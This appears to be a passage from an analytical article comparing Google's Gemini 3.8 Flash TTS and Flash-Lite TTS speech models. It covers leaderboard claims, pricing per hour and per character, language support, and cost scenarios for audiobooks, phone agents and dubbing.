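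*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, a study of speech models in ten Indian languages, found that listeners' votes vary so much partly because a single vote combines all the qualities a listener cares about, and partly because the languages themselves are so varied. The study therefore controlled the sentences carefully and asked listeners about separate qualities of the speech. It also included sentences that mix languages, as many Indians do in conversation. Google's single Hindi score doesn't show whether its models can handle such sentences.

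### Whether the models topped the benchmarks

Deutscher called the new models "benchmark-topping" in a headline at launch, which is fair for Google's own table. One of the two ranks first in all seven languages, and they take the top two places in five. In English and Hindi, Sonic 3.6 ranks between them.

However, Google chose the competitors. The table leaves out Simba 3.2 and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus, the two models ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS on Artificial Analysis' August leaderboard. It also has no score for Sonic 3.6 in Japanese, Vietnamese or Arabic, where Google's lead looks largest. Google's better model leads the best competitor by 113 to 184 points in those languages, compared with 2 to 63 points in the four languages where Sonic 3.6 has a score. Confirming the 2-point lead in Hindi would take more than 100,000 direct votes.

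The missing scores don't fully explain Google's larger lead in Japanese and Arabic, because its lead over ElevenLabs v3 alone is also larger in those languages than in English. The claim is therefore strongest for Japanese and Arabic, at least against ElevenLabs v3 and OpenAI. In English, the evidence supports ranking Google in a small leading group, but not clearly first.

Google's table also includes ElevenLabs v3 rather than its successor, v4. In the French part of VOICE-H, v4 leads v3 by 97 points, and the low end of that estimate is above 60. Google's table does not include French, the language in which Flash TTS finished fourth.

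## Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS compared by price, quality and use

Flash TTS costs 50% more than Flash-Lite TTS, but listeners on Voice Arena slightly preferred Flash-Lite in English. Whether Flash TTS is worth the extra money depends on the job, though for a single audiobook the difference is too small to matter much.

### What an hour of speech costs

Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* lists both 3.8 models at half price until 31 December 2026. An hour of speech has 3,600 seconds, which at 25 audio tokens a second makes 90,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS costs $20 per million audio tokens, so an hour costs 90,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $1.80. The same calculation gives these prices for the other models:

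| Model | Script, per million tokens | Audio, per million tokens | Audio for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash TTS, until 31 December 2026 | $0.50 | $9 | $0.81 |
| Flash TTS, from 1 January 2027 | $1.00 | $18 | $1.62 |
| Flash-Lite TTS, until 31 December 2026 | $0.50 | $6 | $0.54 |
| Flash-Lite TTS, from 1 January 2027 | $1.00 | $12 | $1.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $1.00 | $20 | $1.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | $0.50 | $10 | $0.90 |

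The price list applies the rate of 25 tokens a second to the 3.8 models too, which confirms that one request can produce about 43 minutes of audio.

The script for an hour of narration is about 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. It costs 0.6 cents now and will cost 1.2 cents from January.

Flash-Lite TTS will cost more in January than Flash TTS does in December. A publisher could save about $8 on a ten-hour audiobook by generating it with Flash TTS before the new year, which is too little to justify rushing the editing. A company with 10,000 hours of finished scripts would save $8,100.

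Even at full price, Flash TTS is 10% cheaper than 3.1 Flash TTS, and Flash-Lite TTS is 40% cheaper. But at full price, Flash-Lite TTS will no longer be cheaper than the old Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, which Google Cloud lists at half the 3.1 rate. VoiceRadar, however, reported in April that 3.1 Flash TTS kept the 2.5 model's price.

These prices are for Google Cloud customers. In May 2026, Google's separate price list for the Gemini API had the same standard rates for 3.1 Flash TTS, so the two services probably charge the same for the 3.8 models too.

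Google Cloud labels both 3.8 models "Preview", but Google DeepMind lists them as generally available. The labels may refer to different services, since Google planned to add its enterprise API after the launch. A bank that doesn't allow preview software in its phone system should ask Google which label applies to the service it uses.

### Free use, batch rates and custom voices

Google Cloud offers no free use of any Gemini TTS model, including 3.1 Flash TTS. But in May the Gemini API offered 3.1 Flash TTS free within limits, so the Cloud list doesn't rule out free use of the 3.8 models through the API. Google used content from free accounts, but not paid ones, to improve its products. A novelist with an unpublished manuscript may therefore prefer to pay 81 cents an hour.

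Google also had a batch rate for 3.1 Flash TTS, which halved the price to 90 cents per hour of speech for developers who submitted many requests together and could wait for the results. Google Cloud gives no batch rate for the 3.8 models. If Google applied the same discount to their January prices, an hour would cost 81 cents with Flash TTS and 54 cents with Flash-Lite TTS, the same as during the introductory offer.

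The price list has no separate charge for designing, replicating or storing a voice with the 3.8 models, so speech in a custom voice appears to cost the same as speech in a ready-made one. With Google's older Chirp 3 voices, speech costs $60 per million characters in a replicated voice and $30 in a ready-made one.

### Why prices per character are hard to compare

Chirp 3 charges for the length of the text, while Gemini charges mainly for the length of the recording. To compare them, a buyer has to know how fast the voice speaks. Let p be the price of a million audio tokens and k the number of characters the voice reads in a second. A million seconds of speech contains 25 million tokens and k million characters, so the equivalent price per million characters is

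q = 25p / k

At 150 words a minute and six characters a word, counting the space, k is 15. Flash TTS at its January price then costs 25 × 18 / 15 = $30 per million characters, the same as a ready-made Chirp 3 voice. Flash-Lite TTS costs $20.

The result depends on the reading speed. If a narrator reads a bedtime story at 100 words a minute, 9,000 words take an hour and a half, and the January price with Flash TTS rises from $1.62 to $2.43, while the Chirp 3 price stays at $1.62.

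The language makes a bigger difference, because one Japanese character often stands for a whole syllable or word. A Japanese newsreader reads roughly 300 characters a minute, so an hour of Japanese has about 18,000 characters instead of 54,000. Google Cloud counts each as one character, even though it takes up several bytes. That hour would cost 54 cents with Chirp 3, but would still cost $1.62 with Flash TTS from January.

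Free allowances and subscriptions further complicate the comparison. Chirp 3's ready-made voices are free for the first million characters a month, or about 18 hours of English. In 2025, ElevenLabs' Pro plan cost $99 a month and covered 500,000 characters with its higher-quality models. That came to about $10.70 per hour of speech for a customer who used the whole allowance, and twice that for one who used half.

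OpenAI bills for tokens, as Google does. When it released gpt-4o-mini-tts in March 2025, it estimated the cost at 1.5 cents a minute, or 90 cents an hour. That is a little more than Flash TTS costs under the introductory offer and less than either 3.8 model will cost in January. The OpenAI and ElevenLabs prices are over a year old and may have changed, but a modest price cut would not have closed the gap between Google and ElevenLabs.

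### How the two models differ

Both models accept requests in the same format, so a developer can switch between them by changing the model name from "gemini-3.8-flash-tts" to "gemini-3.8-flash-lite-tts". This makes it easy to generate the same scene with both and ask a colleague which version they prefer, without saying which model produced it.

| | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in Google's language list | 132 | 103 |
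| Input limit | 8K tokens | 8K tokens |
| Output limit | 64K tokens | 64K tokens |
| Speech in designed or replicated voices | Yes | Yes |
| Two-speaker scenes | Yes, and better for overlapping speech | Yes |
| Speed | No official figure | No official figure |
| Google's main recommended uses | Acting, complex dialogue, dialects, long narration | Bulk production, voice agents, reading text aloud, dubbing |

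The language counts come from the table in Google's developer guide, which lists a language twice if it can be written in two scripts. The 29 entries that only Flash TTS covers include small languages such as Latgalian, but also Swedish, Finnish, Thai and Swahili. Neither model's list includes Ukrainian or Urdu. A company with customers in many countries should check which model covers their languages before comparing prices.

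Google publishes no speed measurements. Google DeepMind calls generation with both models "impressively fast", and the developer guide describes Flash-Lite TTS as the fast one. Willison's clip, made with Flash TTS, took about a quarter of its playing time to generate. Total generation time matters to an audiobook producer, but someone on the phone notices only the wait before the first sound, which can be long even when the total is short.

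### Which model can design a voice

A footnote on Google DeepMind's product page limits voice design to Flash TTS, but Google's developer guide lists it as supported by both models.

The two pages probably mean different things by it. Google DeepMind's footnote follows a passage about creating voices from a description, while the guide's table may show which models can speak in a voice already designed. Google's instructions say the 3.8 models accept the ID of a designed voice. If this reading is right, Flash TTS creates the voice and either model can use it.

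The disagreement then makes little difference for most developers. The Glasgow museum could design its ferry captain's voice once and have Flash-Lite TTS read the tour. It could check that this works by requesting one sentence from each model with the voice's ID.

There is no sign that Google changed the rule after launch. On launch day, 杨 described designing voices from scratch as a feature of Flash TTS, and Google DeepMind's page still had the footnote in late November. The feature was already marked as available in both models in the guide in October, so the guide and the footnote conflicted for at least several weeks.

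### The models in Google's own products

杨 reports that Gemini Notebook uses Flash TTS and Google Vids uses Flash-Lite TTS. These choices roughly follow Google's advice to developers to use Flash TTS for complex dialogue. Notebook can turn a user's documents into a conversation between two hosts, while Vids mostly needs a single narrator for a work video.

Google DeepMind's advice on podcasts is less consistent. It lists podcast creation as a use for Flash-Lite TTS but recommends Flash TTS for two-speaker dialogue, which many podcasts use. Hume's multi-speaker scores for the two models are almost equal, so a podcast producer could start with Flash-Lite TTS and switch to Flash TTS if the hosts sound stiff.

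Vids had used 3.1 Flash TTS since April, when Google (2026) added 30 voices and 16 languages, bringing the total to 24 languages. Users could type instructions such as "Read this like you're excited" along with the script. The 3.8 models would read that sentence aloud if it were in the transcript, so Google presumably had to separate instructions from the script when it changed models.

### An audiobook with regional accents

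Suppose a publisher is producing a ten-hour audiobook of a novel set in Glasgow. Google recommends Flash TTS for regional dialects, difficult pronunciations and long narration, all of which apply here. From January, generating the audio will cost $16.20 with Flash TTS and $10.80 with Flash-Lite TTS. Paying an editor to listen to all ten hours will cost far more than the $5.40 difference, so even a slight reduction in mistakes would justify using Flash TTS.

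There is little evidence that Flash TTS makes fewer mistakes. Its strong accent score in Hume's tests is for creating voices, and Flash-Lite TTS has no comparable score. Once the publisher has a Glaswegian voice, both models work from the same reference audio, so Flash-Lite TTS might keep the accent just as well. Google hasn't published a test of this, or of how consistent each model's voice stays over ten hours.

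The publisher should still choose Flash TTS, because the possible saving is too small to justify much testing. A more useful test would be to have someone from Glasgow listen to a chapter with a lot of dialogue.

### A telephone agent

Google recommends Flash-Lite TTS for automated agents that answer a company's phone. These agents speak in short turns, so stability over a long recording matters less. Traditional phone lines also cut off high frequencies, which reduces any advantage Flash TTS has in fidelity.

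If a call lasts five minutes and the agent speaks for half of it, the model produces 150 seconds of speech, or 3,750 tokens. From January, that will cost 4.5 cents with Flash-Lite TTS and 6.75 cents with Flash TTS. For 100,000 calls a month, the bills would be $4,500 and $6,750. The company must also pay for the phone line, software that transcribes the caller, and the language model that writes the replies.

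Callers who interrupt add to the cost. The model generates speech faster than the agent plays it, so when a caller interrupts, the model may have already generated the rest of the reply, and the company will probably pay for it. Splitting long replies into shorter turns, as Google advises, would reduce this waste.

The delay before each reply could determine whether the company uses either model. In April, VoiceRadar named Cartesia's Sonic 3 one of the two leading products for voice agents and put its delay before the first sound at 40 milliseconds. Google has no comparable figure for the 3.8 models. The company would have to measure the delay on its own phone system, including the time its language model takes to write the first words.

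A company could also use a Live model, which handles the whole conversation. In May, Google charged $12 per million audio tokens for speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the same as the January price of Flash-Lite TTS, plus half a cent for each minute of audio from the caller. The newer Live models may cost more or less. A company that wants to check every reply before the caller hears it would still have good reason to use a TTS model.

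A pharmacy's agent has to pronounce drug names, and Google recommends Flash TTS for difficult pronunciations. The pharmacy could send only the sentences with drug names to Flash TTS, but the voice might change slightly in the middle of a call. Using Flash TTS for the whole call would be simpler and would cost an extra 2.25 cents.

### Bulk dubbing

Suppose a training company wants to dub 500 hours of speech into Mexican Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Japanese and Swedish, for a total of 2,000 hours. Google recommends Flash-Lite TTS for video dubbing and bulk production, but that model doesn't support Swedish. Listeners on Voice Arena clearly preferred Flash TTS in Japanese, but their preferences in Spanish and Portuguese gave little reason to pay more for it.

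| Choice of model, at January prices | Cost of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Flash TTS for all four languages | $3,240 |
| Flash-Lite TTS for Spanish and Portuguese, Flash TTS for Japanese and Swedish | $2,700 |

The mixed choice saves $540. If the presenter has agreed to have her voice replicated, both models can use the copy, but the company should check that it sounds like the same woman in all four languages.

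The table assumes that every first take is usable, which is unlikely in dubbing. A translated sentence often takes longer to say than the original, so the company may have to shorten the translation or generate several takes and keep the one that fits. With three takes of every line, the mixed choice would cost $8,100.

Retakes can also cancel out the saving from the cheaper model. Flash TTS costs 1.5 times as much, so Flash-Lite TTS remains cheaper only if it needs fewer than 1.5 times as many takes. The company could test this by dubbing one video with both models and counting the takes its editors reject. The test is worth doing because the result would apply to all 2,000 hours.
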